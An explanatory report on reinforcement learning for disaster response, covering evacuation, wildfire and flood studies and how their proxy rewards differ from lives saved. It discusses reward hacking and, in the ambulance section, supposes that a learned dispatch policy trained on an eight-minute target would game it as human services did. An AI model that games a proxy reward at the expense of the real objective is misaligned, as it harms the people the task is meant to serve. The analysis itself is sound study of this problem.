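# Reinforcement learning for disaster response: rewarding lives saved and damage avoided, and the risks of optimising such measures

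## How a disaster-response policy is learned

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error. Each decision produces a number, called the reward, and training changes the rule to increase the total reward. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried using it in disaster response to decide which stranded people a helicopter should load, where a fire crew should cut a firebreak, or when a town should put out sandbags. Nearly all of this work happens in computer simulations.

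In ordinary emergency planning, a person writes rules for what to do, such as deploying when the forecast reaches a given number of centimetres. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies which outcomes are good, and how good, and the system learns the behaviour through training. Ding (2026), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as the field's central idea. The learned behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the designer scores outcomes.

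### Two boats and three districts

A small invented example introduces the vocabulary. A river has flooded three districts of a town. Eight people are waiting for rescue in Eastside, four in Mill and three in Harbour. The town has two boats that each carry four people, and a round trip to any district takes an hour. Two hours of daylight remain. Debris is filling the only channel into Harbour, and there is a 50% chance that the channel will close permanently at the end of the first hour.

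The *state* consists of how many people are waiting in each district, whether the channel is open, and how much daylight is left when the decision is made. An *action* sends each boat to a district, so there are nine possible actions. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It depends partly on the action, because the boats reduce the number of people waiting, and partly on chance, because the channel may close. The *reward* here is the number of people the boats bring to dry ground in that hour. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run from the first decision to dusk.

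The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor (introduced below), make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the Markov assumption, which is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the state came about. If boat crews slow down as they tire, the state must include the hours they have worked, or the model is wrong.

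Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, weighted by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … If each step is an hour and each rescue earns a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 a person rescued in the second hour adds 0.9 to the return.

If both boats go to Eastside first, they rescue eight people in the first hour. In the second hour they can clear Mill and, if the channel is still open, Harbour, so the expected second reward is 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 and the expected return is 8 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 12.95. If one boat goes to Harbour and the other to Eastside, they rescue only seven people in the first hour but can reach the remaining eight in the second. The return is then 7 + 0.9 × 8 = 14.2, and no other opening move gives a higher return.

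The *value function* captures this difference. It gives the expected return from a state onward under a given policy, so a move can be judged by the state it leads to as well as by its immediate reward. The Bellman equation combines the two: the best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, for whichever available action makes that sum largest. The boat problem has at most 9 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 360 states at each hour, so a spreadsheet can solve it exactly by working backwards from dusk.

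Real problems quickly become too large to tabulate, so the program has to learn an approximation from samples. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Decision Support in Multi-Domain Mass Evacuation Operations* (Rempel and Shiell, 2023) models 2,000 people from a cruise ship stranded on an Arctic shore. At the start, 1,900 of them are uninjured, and their health then declines through a series of triage categories, or classes of urgency. Even if nobody dies before the next decision, those 1,900 can spread over the four living categories in about 1.1 billion ways.

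### One turn of the training loop

The fire and flood studies below mostly use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. It typically trains two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the value function. Applied to the boats, one turn of the loop goes like this:

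1. The simulator sets up the flood, with fifteen people waiting, two boats and an open channel.
2. The policy network takes the state as input and puts out a probability for each of the nine actions. The program draws one action at random according to those probabilities.
3. The simulator moves the boats, settles by a random draw whether the channel closes, and returns the number of people landed. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until dusk, over a whole batch of episodes.
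4. The program compares the rewards that followed each action with the value network's prediction, and adjusts both networks.

The comparison in step 4 yields the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the result was than predicted. Suppose the value network predicts 13 for the opening state. A run that sends a boat to Harbour first and then collects everyone else scores 14.2, an advantage of +1.2, so the update raises the probability of that opening. A run that sends both boats to Eastside and then finds the channel closed scores 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 11.6, so the update lowers the probability of that opening. But if the channel stays open, the same gamble scores 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 14.3, slightly more than the safe opening, so a single lucky run would push the policy the wrong way. The gamble's average score of 12.95 emerges only over many runs, which is one reason why training needs so many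 episodes.

The "proximal" part of PPO is meant to stop one batch of episodes from changing the policy too much. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the old policy chose the Harbour opening with probability 0.10, raising that probability past 0.12 does not increase the objective until the program has collected fresh episodes. Schulman's group tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty, the average was −0.39, which is worse than random, although it was negative only because of a very bad result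 on one task.

Operations researchers call reinforcement learning methods approximate dynamic programming, and Rempel and Shiell use both terms for one framework. Their program stores value estimates for groups of similar states. When a helicopter or ship arrives, the program adds the number of people in each possible load to the stored estimate for the crowd that would stay behind, and normally picks the load with the highest sum. The exploration rate was 0.25, so about one training decision in four was a trial choice instead. The program then simulates what follows and moves the stored estimate towards the result. The whole run, including ten million iterations, took 23.3 hours on an ordinary four-core processor.

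PPO adjusts the policy directly and uses the value estimates to evaluate actions, whereas the evacuation program learns only the values and derives its policy from them. At this scale, neither method is guaranteed to find the best policy, or even a good one. Researchers therefore compare the learned policy with a *rule-based comparator*, a simple hand-written or tuned rule for the same task.

### Why the errors happen in a simulator

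The unlucky choice of Eastside harmed nobody, because no real people were waiting in Harbour. An untrained policy chooses more or less at random. It improves only by making bad choices and being updated on the results, which no emergency service could allow with real casualties.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough training data. In *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels*, Sano, Casagrande and colleagues (2026) trained a flood-response policy for the Lido di Venezia on 500,000 hourly decisions per training run, equivalent to 57 years of continuous storm. Their simulator replays water levels from the 1983 to 2024 tide-gauge record and uses simple modelling rules to estimate the flooding on land and the effects of each action.

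Because training needs so much data, the speed of the simulator is a practical limit on research. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) built *JaxWildfire*, a wildfire simulator that runs many fires in parallel on graphics processors, and report a speed-up of 6 to 35 times over existing software. A simulated fire, unlike a real one, can also be replayed from an earlier moment. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulator in which a researcher can restore any moment and try a different action under the same random events, and so measure how much burning one crew's work prevented.

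Some simulators are based on a particular disaster. In *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2025) calibrated theirs to the temperature, humidity and wind of the Palisades fire of January 2025. They gave the policy two air tankers and perfect, real-time information, and acknowledge that the real firefighting force was nothing like this. The policy was trained only on the simulated fire, including any errors in the simulation.

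### The tasks

In fire suppression, the number of possible decisions grows quickly as units are added. Moghaddasi puts four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At every step, each unit picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a suppression choice, which gives the team about 25.6 billion possible joint actions. The program therefore chooses for each unit separately, using a map window of 21 by 21 cells around the unit and a coarse summary of the whole fire. Because each decision rests on a partial view of the state, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP. All eight units share one reward, the negative of the burning added in that step. *HIVEX* (Siedler, 2025) includes two more wildfire tasks in a public collection of test environments.

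The flood policy for the Lido has far fewer options. Venice's emergency plan requires a public alert and a full evacuation at fixed water levels. Sano and colleagues leave those to the plan and train the policy on the five actions that a duty officer decides by judgement: keep watching, lay sandbags, close a road, open a shelter, or evacuate people who need help. The policy chooses the action and its timing, while the simulator sets the location, sending sandbags to the zone with the deepest forecast flooding.

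*GREAT-EER* (2026) trains a network to route vehicles that pick up evacuees. The reward is the number of people evacuated, or zero if a vehicle exceeds its maximum travel time, which discourages risky routes when travel times are uncertain.

*Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys work published between 2019 and 2024 on what to do after a disaster has struck. According to the survey, search and rescue is usually modelled as an "orienteering problem", in which a team with limited time chooses a route through sites of different value. The window for finding survivors is typically 72 hours. One study in the survey uses reinforcement learning to schedule several drones when the value of a site changes over time. In casualty transport, researchers had long used MDPs to decide which ambulance goes where, and they turned to learning when the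 models grew too complex to solve exactly. A recent example, *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents* (2025), presents a learned system that recommends hospitals for simulated patients based on the severity of their injuries, their need for specialist care and the room each hospital has.

*The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (2023) studies relief logistics, the distribution of food, water and medicine, using trucks and drones. It reports that earlier learning-based work mostly handled small cases without uncertainty. One earlier study had at most eight demand points and twelve time periods. Pu and colleagues are hopeful about learning methods where plans must change in real time, but they list interpretability, stability and generalisation to new situations as open problems.

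### ResQ, and what the reward stands for

When Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Houston in August 2017, thousands of calls swamped the 911 line. People posted their addresses on Twitter instead, while volunteers with boats sat idle because nobody knew where to send them. *Coordinating Disaster Emergency Response with Heuristic Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to cover the whole process, from calls for help to dispatch. The researchers collected 173,315 tweets about the storm and trained classifiers that identified 16,535 from victims and 13,953 from volunteers. They then placed both groups on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each two miles across.

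In the ResQ system, every volunteer with a boat is an agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right on a grid at each step. An agent receives a reward for reaching a victim and a penalty for leaving the grid. ResQ builds on Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Among the actions with the highest estimates, ResQ prefers the one that brings boats closest to victims. With this preference, training settled after 24 episodes, against 208 without it. ResQ reached all the victims in 5.0 steps on average, compared with 5.4 for plain reinforcement learning and 9.6 for a greedy rule that always sends boats to the nearest victim.

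The study used real tweets but simulated the rescues on the grid. The simulation assumes that victims stay where they are and that their condition never worsens. It also leaves out the time to load a boat and reach a shelter, which it treats as constant.

The greedy rule collected more reward per episode than plain reinforcement learning, 182.7 against 172.0, yet took nearly twice as long to reach everybody. Time is what matters to a family stranded on a roof, and the reward ranks these two methods in the wrong order on time. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by also reporting reward per step. They had recommended reinforcement learning for goals that are hard to model precisely, provided there are reward signals "correlated with the objective", which is a much weaker condition than requiring the reward to equal the objective.

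The *true objective* is what the responsible people want from the response, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy reward* is a measurable quantity used in its place during training. Suppose a town wants clean streets and pays its sweepers by the weight of rubbish they collect. Weight is a fair guide to cleanliness as long as the sweepers work as they always have, but once they try to collect as much weight as possible, they look for wet leaves and builders' rubble and leave the broken glass. Training similarly optimises a policy for the proxy reward over millions of repetitions. This report uses *reward hacking* to mean that the resulting policy does worse by the true objective than an ordinary policy would.

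Every reward in this field is a proxy to some degree. On the Lido, the stated objective is to save lives while keeping displacement and cost low, but the simulator does not model deaths. The main term of the reward counts the residents of every zone under at least 20 centimetres of modelled water, so a tenant on the third floor counts the same as one in a basement. The reward in the boat example also ignored differences in danger. It was the number of people landed, so a man with hypothermia in Mill counted the same as a healthy person waiting in Eastside.

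## Counting lives saved in rescue and evacuation

Writing "save as many lives as possible" as a formula requires deciding when a person counts as saved and assuming something about what happens to the people left behind. Rempel and Shiell made both choices in the simplest possible way in their model of an Arctic evacuation, and their results look wrong at first sight.

### The Arctic evacuation in numbers

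In the scenario, a cruise ship has an accident in the Northwest Passage in August. Lifeboats bring all 2,000 people to a nearby shore, where the crew sort them into colour-coded triage categories. Rempel and Shiell put 100 people in the injured categories, using the Costa Concordia disaster, which killed 32 people and injured 64, as a rough guide.

| Triage category | Treatment needed | People at the start | Places taken on a vehicle | Mean time before the next category |
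|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | None | 1,900 | 1 | 120 hours |
| Green | Routine | 40 | 1 | 48 hours |
| Yellow | Early | 30 | 3 (stretcher) | 8 hours |
| Red | Immediate | 30 | 3 (stretcher) | 1.5 hours |
| Black | Deceased | 0 | Not carried | None |

Without rescue, everyone moves down the table one category at a time until they die. The time spent in each category follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of still being in it after t hours is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean in the last column. Somebody in red when the crew finish sorting has a 7% chance (e^(−4/1.5)) of being alive four hours later. The means are rules of thumb from a medical professional. The figure for red comes from the advice to treat a heart attack within 90 minutes. Rempel and Shiell call these times the greatest source of uncertainty in the scenario.

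A coast guard ship with 50 places arrives at hour 4 and comes back every 16 hours. A military helicopter with ten places arrives at hour 48 and comes back every three. At each arrival the policy decides how many people from each triage category go aboard, and the reward is the number loaded:

C = x(white) + x(green) + x(yellow) + x(red)

The return is the plain sum of these rewards. It has no discount factor, so a person loaded on the tenth day counts as much as one loaded on the first. Rempel and Shiell simulated the learned policy and four comparators many times, with these results:

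| Policy | How it fills a vehicle | Mean number evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Green-first | Green, then white, then red, then yellow | 1,504 |
| Learned | Highest reward plus estimated future value | 1,434 |
| Myopic | As many people as fit, with ties broken at random | 1,255 |
| Critical-first | Red, then yellow, then green, then white | 987 |
| Random | Any allowed load | 823 |

Most people would expect a rescue service to use the critical-first order, which Rempel and Shiell describe as perhaps "the most humane, or compassionate policy". It evacuates 517 fewer people than a rule that puts walking casualties and the uninjured ahead of everyone on a stretcher. The learned policy also leaves most stretcher cases on the shore.

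### Why the critically injured stay behind

The ship can carry 50 people who can walk, for a reward of 50, or 16 people on stretchers and two who can walk, for a reward of 18. The helicopter can carry ten people who can walk, or three on stretchers and one who can walk.

Places on the vehicles are scarce for most of the operation. If every place went to someone who could walk, the two vehicles would pick up the 2,000th person at hour 330, almost two weeks after the start. Without rescue, an uninjured person in this model lives for 177.5 hours on average (the sum of the four mean times in the table), or little more than a week, so many people die before a place comes free. Each stretcher takes up three places, and anyone who is given a place is usually taking one that somebody else needed to survive.

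Most of the critical casualties die waiting for rescue, before the policy has any decision to make. About 28 of the 30 people who started in the red category have died by the time the ship first arrives. When the helicopter arrives two days in, hardly anyone still on the shore who started in yellow or red can be alive.

Only 60 people need a stretcher at the start, but while they are taken first, others who are waiting become stretcher cases too. At the model's rates, if nobody had left the shore, about eight people an hour would be passing from green to yellow at around hour 100. The ship and the helicopter together can move two stretchers an hour, so under the critical-first rule they keep carrying stretchers for days while the rest of the party declines.

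The same reasoning puts green ahead of white. People in both categories take one place each, but a person in green who misses the ship has about a 15% chance of dying before it returns, compared with less than 1% for a person in white. A person in green who survives the wait may also need three places by then. This accounts for the gap of 249 people between the green-first rule and the myopic policy. As long as enough walkers remain, the two policies fill every place and earn the same reward on every trip, and they differ only in whom they leave for later.

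Rempel and Shiell conclude that estimating the future value of a decision adds nothing in this scenario, since a rule without such an estimate did best. The gap suggests a narrower conclusion, that future effects matter a good deal but someone who understands the problem can account for them with a fixed loading order, without a value function. Training was moving the learned policy towards the same order. After a million iterations it took white and green evacuees in fairly even numbers and almost nobody on a stretcher, and the share of green grew with further training.

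### A flaw or the right answer?

Leaving the stretcher cases is correct if the goal is the largest number of survivors, as it was for Rempel and Shiell. Within their model, every alternative that favours the critically injured saves fewer people. They also cite earlier research on emergency priorities which found that taking the most urgent cases first does not always save the most lives. A service that finds the result unacceptable has a different objective, such as a duty to the person in the greatest danger, and would have to add that duty to the reward or use it to limit the permitted actions.

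The learned policy also evacuated fewer people than a simple rule. Green-first loading, which a ship's officer could memorise, evacuated 70 more people and finished in about three quarters of the time. Rempel and Shiell then tested both in 48 scenarios with up to six ships and six helicopters, and green-first did better at every fleet size. The learned policy was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had trained with only one vehicle of each kind. Still, if it had been compared only with random loading, it would have looked successful, with 1,434 people evacuated against 823.

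The reward has a larger gap than either of these. The model gives it when a person is loaded and does not track anyone's health after that, on board, at the forward base or on the flight south. Suppose that the journey to the base takes half of each cycle (eight hours by ship, an hour and a half by helicopter) and that nobody is treated on the way. At the model's rates, about 0.5% of red casualties would reach the base alive by ship and 37% by helicopter, compared with 45% and 94% of yellow casualties.

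A reward for arriving alive would therefore make the critical-first rule look even worse on the ship. It would also reflect that a stretcher case has a fair chance of surviving the trip by helicopter and a poor chance by ship, whereas the present reward distinguishes the two vehicles only by size and timing. Rempel and Shiell found that loads for the ship and the helicopter can be chosen independently, but this may not hold under the new reward. They acknowledge that rewarding arrival in the south could alter the best loading order.

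*Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (Fischer, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2025) describes a training game for the US Army in which human players, rather than a learned policy, move casualties through a chain of treatment posts. The game scores the patient's journey to care, and players earn nothing just for loading a helicopter. It draws two time limits for each urgent patient, one for reaching basic care and one for getting from there to a better-equipped post. If either limit is missed, the patient dies and the players lose ten points. For survivors, the score falls with the time taken to reach the better-equipped post.

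Rempel (2026) has since published the Arctic model as open-source software, *pyMassEvac*, which standard reinforcement learning programs can train on. The package adds medical care at the evacuation site, for instance on a ship offshore, where people can recover to a less urgent triage category. A policy must now choose whom to load, whom to treat, and whom to return from treatment to the transport queue. The package includes the green-first and critical-first rules, and a yellow-first rule for people who need care soon but have hours left. Its parameters include the rates at which health declines on shore and recovers in care, but none covers health during the journey.

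The software is probably most useful for testing the effect of different assumptions. A planner can make the helicopter first arrive sooner, as if it had been stationed nearby for the summer, or slow the survivors' rate of decline, as if they had better medical kit. Rempel and Shiell left open how far their ranking of policies depends on the rates of decline, and the package can answer this kind of question with many repeated runs.

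### Saved compared with what?

Only 100 people in the scenario began injured, so at least 1,404 of the 1,504 people evacuated under the green-first rule were uninjured at the start. They count as saved because the model assumes that everyone who stays on the shore eventually dies. This assumption about what would have happened without the rescue, called a *counterfactual baseline*, is pessimistic for an August landing with lifeboats, local help and medical technicians on the spot.

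If the baseline subtracted the same number from every policy's score, it would not change their ranking. It matters because people differ in their chance of surviving if left behind. If a person has a chance s of surviving without a place, giving them one adds 1 − s to the expected number of survivors, assuming that everyone taken aboard lives. Rempel and Shiell's reward is exact when s is zero for everyone. If the uninjured could wait safely for a fortnight, s would be close to 1 for 1,900 people, and loading them would save almost nobody.

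A small change to the Arctic scenario reverses the loading order. The figures below, calculated from the model's rates of decline, compare two baselines for the ship's first visit. In the first, nobody left behind gets another chance of rescue, and in the second, a large vessel with room for everyone arrives 16 hours later.

| Triage category | Chance of dying within 16 hours if left | Lives gained per place, no later rescue | Lives gained per place, room for all after 16 hours |
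|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Green | 15% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Yellow | 83% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Red | Almost 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If no later rescue is coming, patients who can walk are worth three times as much per place as stretcher cases. If a large vessel is on its way, the best order is red, yellow, green, then white, which is the critical-first rule that came fourth in the study. The patients and the definition of a life saved are the same in both cases. The published scenario is closer to the case with no later rescue, because places are short for so long. In the tests with larger fleets, Rempel and Shiell compared only the learned and green-first policies, so their results do not show whether critical-first catches up when more ships are available.

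*GREAT-EER* trains a network to route buses through San Francisco, collecting people from up to 200 pick-up points. It assumes that anyone the buses don't reach drives to safety, so the buses are meant to keep cars off the road. The reward is the number of people collected, which shouldn't be read as the number of lives saved. Collecting someone earns the same reward whether or not their household has a car, although in a real fire the bus might save the life of someone without a car and make no difference to someone with one.

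The zero for a late return exists to protect the crews, but it applies to the whole tour. If a bus has already brought 45 people to the shelter and then overruns by a minute on its next trip, the episode scores the same as if it had collected nobody. The risk worth taking under this reward therefore depends on how many people the bus has already collected. Suppose a bus has collected 40 people and could fetch five more, with probability p of being late. The detour raises the expected reward if 45(1 − p) is greater than 40, that is, if p is below 11%. For a bus that has collected only ten people, the limit is 33%, even though the danger to the driver is the same.

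In the experiments, the penalty worked as intended. The test simulated 100 evacuations, each with one bus and a one-hour limit, in which journeys took longer or shorter than expected. A network that had trained with uncertain travel times and could adjust its route on the way was never late. Fixed plans from a network trained without uncertainty overran in 9 cases. Overruns rose to 15 when the program solved each problem many times and kept the plan that collected the most people, probably because the better plans left less time to spare. The uncertainty was mild, with 95% of travel times within a tenth of the expected value. Blocked roads and panicking drivers would make travel times vary much more.

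### Lives, life-years and chances of survival

Even with a sound baseline, a reward could add up quantities other than lives. Suppose a helicopter has one free place and two people need it. A 30-year-old woman, with perhaps 50 years left to live, has a 90% chance of surviving if she waits and 98% if she flies. An 80-year-old man, with perhaps eight years left, has a 30% chance if he waits and 70% if he flies.

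A reward of one per person loaded gives the same score for flying the man or the woman. A reward for each passenger's chance of survival favours the woman, at 0.98 against 0.70. A reward for the expected lives gained by flying favours the man, because flying raises his chance of survival by 0.40 and hers by only 0.08. A reward for life-years multiplies each gain by the years that the person can expect to live, which gives 3.2 for him and 4.0 for her, so it favours the woman again. A report could describe any of these four measures as lives saved.

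The published systems here mostly count people. The Arctic model has to, because its state records only the number of people in each triage category, not their ages. *GREAT-EER* lets each pick-up point have a value different from its headcount, for example to favour children, but its experiments set the two equal. Counting life-years requires more information than a triage tag carries. It also gives old people less weight, which is a question of fairness as much as of measurement. Putting a money value on a life departs even further from a headcount.

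Survival probabilities are easier to obtain, at least for some emergencies, and they come with a better definition of a survivor. The ambulance studies below count patients as survivors if they are discharged from hospital alive. This is a much stricter test than being loaded onto a helicopter, although the studies still don't count deaths after discharge.

### Minutes in place of lives

Emergency services often measure time instead of lives saved, because time is easy to record and outcomes are hard to trace. The same substitution appears in reinforcement learning. *Factorized Deep Q-Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Victim Tagging* (Cardei and Doryab, 2025) trains a team of simulated responders to attach triage tags to casualties after a mass-casualty incident, with the objective of finishing as early as possible. The objective ignores the order of tagging, so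 reaching a dying casualty in the first minute counts the same as reaching them in the fortieth if the last tag goes on at the same time. The learned policy beat simple rules in small incidents, but the rules did better in more complex ones. The best rule was to walk to the nearest untagged casualty and change course if a colleague was closer.

Ambulance planning has the longest experience with time as a proxy for lives. A common North American standard is to reach 90% of urgent calls within eight or nine minutes. Planners call a place "covered" if an ambulance can reach it within the limit, and they choose stations that cover as many calls as possible. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, object that this treats an arrival after one minute and an arrival after eight as equally good, and an arrival just past the limit as worthless. They replace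 the limit with a *survival function*, which gives the patient's probability of survival for each response time. For cardiac arrest, one of the functions they discuss comes from patients in Ontario:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

with t in minutes. It gives 23% at two minutes, 15% at four, 5.9% at eight and 4.6% at nine. Most of the loss happens well inside the limit, and very little happens at the limit itself.

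Suppose a district has one ambulance station and two towns, with 100 cardiac arrests a year in Northtown and 20 in Southtown. If the station is halfway between the towns, ambulances reach both in eight minutes. Coverage is 100%, and the function predicts 120 × 0.059, or about seven survivors. If the station is in Northtown, ambulances reach patients there in two minutes and those in Southtown in sixteen. Coverage drops to 83%, but the expected number of survivors rises to about 23, almost all of them in Northtown.

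The effect is smaller in a real city with many stations. Using data from Edmonton, with 180 demand points and 16 possible sites, Erkut and colleagues found that planning for coverage gave up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than planning for survival, and minimising the average distance gave up to 23.5% fewer. Under coverage planning, adding a ninth station reduced the number of survivors, because the program moved stations to bring distant calls just inside the limit. Once 13 stations covered the whole city, every position for an additional station scored the same.

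A survival function is still a proxy for lives saved. This one describes cardiac arrest, but heart-related calls made up only about 17% of top-priority calls in the researchers' data from nearby Calgary. They argue that the exact shape of the curve hardly matters, since three different curves led to the same choice of stations in Edmonton. That test is weaker than it seems, because one of the curves was another divided by two, and halving every probability cannot change which stations come out best.

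From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The government then made it a key target in its published "star ratings", under which managers of failing services risked their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that by the end of the first year, 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the same target, and found that the only one to meet it was England, which was also the only one to tie it to star ratings.

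Part of the improvement existed only in the records. An official inspection found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times increase, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and fewer calls than expected just after. Services also differed in when they started the clock and in how many emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, from fewer than 10% to more than 50%. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that fell into the top class. Bevan and Hood stress that nobody audited the figures systematically, so how much of the improvement was real is unknown. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether patients fared worse than before the target, so this is not an established case of reward hacking.

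Using a survival function instead of the eight-minute target would have removed most of the gain from the most common kind of false recording. Under the target, recording eight and a half minutes as eight turns a failure into a success. On the Ontario curve, the same change adds 0.7 of a percentage point to one patient's estimated chance of survival. A larger falsification, such as recording eight minutes as four, would still be worthwhile.

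Other responses to the target involved no false records. Bevan and Hood mention strong allegations that some services moved depots from the countryside into towns. They treat this as gaming, but the same move tripled the number of survivors in the Northtown example, so it may have saved lives overall while rural patients waited longer. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, services also sent several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived within eight minutes, and one vehicle in four turned back before reaching the patient. Callers in no immediate danger, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited several hours. A learned dispatch policy without access to the records could not alter recorded response times, but it would still decide how many vehicles to send and where they wait, and a reward based on the eight-minute limit would encourage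 it to make those decisions in the same way.

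## Weighing damage, disruption and cost against lives

An ambulance service can aim for a single quantity, such as minutes or survivors. Flood and fire services have to weigh harms that come in different units, among them people in danger, people sent away from home, lost timber and the cost of crews. Designers usually give each harm a weight and add the results:

reward = −(w₁ × first harm + w₂ × second harm + …)

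Doubling all the weights doubles every reward but leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. Suppose an hour in danger has a weight of 1 and an hour away from home has a weight of 0.2. Sending four people away for an hour to keep one person out of danger for that hour improves the score, but sending six worsens it. Training applies the same trade-off to every decision, including those the designer didn't consider when choosing the weights.

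### Exchange rates on the Lido

Sano and colleagues publish the whole reward for their flood policy on the Lido di Venezia, so anyone can work out its exchange rates. For each hour of a storm, the reward is

r = −(residents of flooded zones)/P − 0.2 × (evacuated residents of dry zones)/P − 0.05 × (crew cost of the action)/5

where P is 15,763, the number of residents, and 5 is the crew budget. People who have left a zone that stays dry count as needlessly displaced. Laying sandbags, opening a shelter and evacuating people who need help each cost one unit of the budget, while watching and closing a road are free. The return adds up these rewards over a 24-hour window without discounting.

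Each hour that one resident spends in a flooded zone (an exposed person-hour) lowers the reward by 1/15,763. Each hour of needless displacement lowers it by a fifth as much. A sandbag deployment lowers the reward by 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01, equivalent to about 158 exposed person-hours. Laying sandbags therefore raises the reward if it spares 158 people an hour of flooding, or 40 people four hours. A street of 30 people that would flood for five hours falls just short, at 150 person-hours. The Lido's 15 zones average about 1,050 residents, so this threshold rarely matters there, but in a district of scattered hamlets it would decide who gets sandbags.

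The simulator does not model deaths, so none of these rates is measured in lives. Converting them would require knowing a person's chance of dying during an hour in a flooded zone.

As printed, the equation also counts the residents of a flooded zone as exposed even if they have left. Evacuation therefore gains nothing if the zone floods and incurs a penalty of 0.2 per person-hour if it stays dry, with the crew cost deducted in both cases. A policy that maximised this reward would never evacuate anybody, which the designers probably did not intend. Of the five discretionary actions, only sandbagging, which adds 40 centimetres of protection an hour after the order, can raise the return.

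Counting only the people who are still in the flooded zone would fix this and give the displacement weight a useful meaning. Suppose a zone will flood with probability q. The average penalty per person-hour is q for leaving people there and 0.2 × (1 − q) for moving them out. Ignoring the crew, evacuation has the lower penalty when q is above 1/6, or about 17%. With a weight of 0.1 the threshold falls to 9%, and with 0.4 it rises to 29%. An emergency planner may well find it easier to say how likely a flood should be before people have to leave than to choose the weight directly.

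### A ranking that depends on the weight

Sano and colleagues tested their policy on 18 storm windows from storms held out of training and tuning, and compared it with three alternatives. The first takes only the actions Venice's plan requires: an alert when the one-hour forecast exceeds 110 centimetres and a full evacuation at 150. The second adds the plan's rough triggers for discretionary actions. The third is a tuned rule that performed best of 300 candidates on 16 other windows. It lays sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reaches 120 centimetres.

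The table gives averages per window. The last three columns add the first two, exposure and displacement, at three different weights and leave out crew cost. Lower is better in every column.

| Policy | Exposed person-hours | Displaced person-hours | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates only | 2,424 | 40,920 | 6,516 | 10,608 | 18,792 |
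| Plan's own heuristics | 1,439 | 47,269 | 6,166 | 10,893 | 20,347 |
| Tuned rule | 308 | 41,721 | 4,480 | 8,652 | 16,996 |
| Learned policy | 262 | 42,007 | 4,463 | 8,663 | 17,065 |

Compared with following the mandates alone, the plan's heuristics remove 985 exposed person-hours and add 6,349 displaced ones, or about 6.4 displaced for each exposed hour removed. The heuristics score better than the mandates alone only if a displaced person-hour is weighted at less than about 0.155 (985/6,349) of an exposed one, so they score better at a weight of 0.1 and worse at 0.2.

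Including crew cost would lower this break-even point, because the heuristics use crews for tasks that the mandates leave undone. The heuristics' lead at a weight of 0.1 is 350 exposed person-hours, which is worth only 2.2 sandbag deployments per window. Sano and colleagues ran 0.1 and 0.4 as alternative scenarios, but storm data cannot show which weight is right. A city council evaluating its emergency plan would get opposite answers from these two weights, although both look reasonable. Neither answer would show whether the plan's evacuations are worthwhile, because this reward gives no credit for evacuation at either weight.

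The tuned rule differs from the mandates only in laying sandbags, which displace nobody, yet the displacement count rises by 801 person-hours per window. The increase must come from how the equation counts residents of zones that the mandatory evacuation had already emptied. When sandbags keep such a zone dry, the equation counts its absent residents as needlessly displaced instead of exposed. So 801 of the 2,116 exposed person-hours that the rule removed, or 38%, were for people who had already evacuated.

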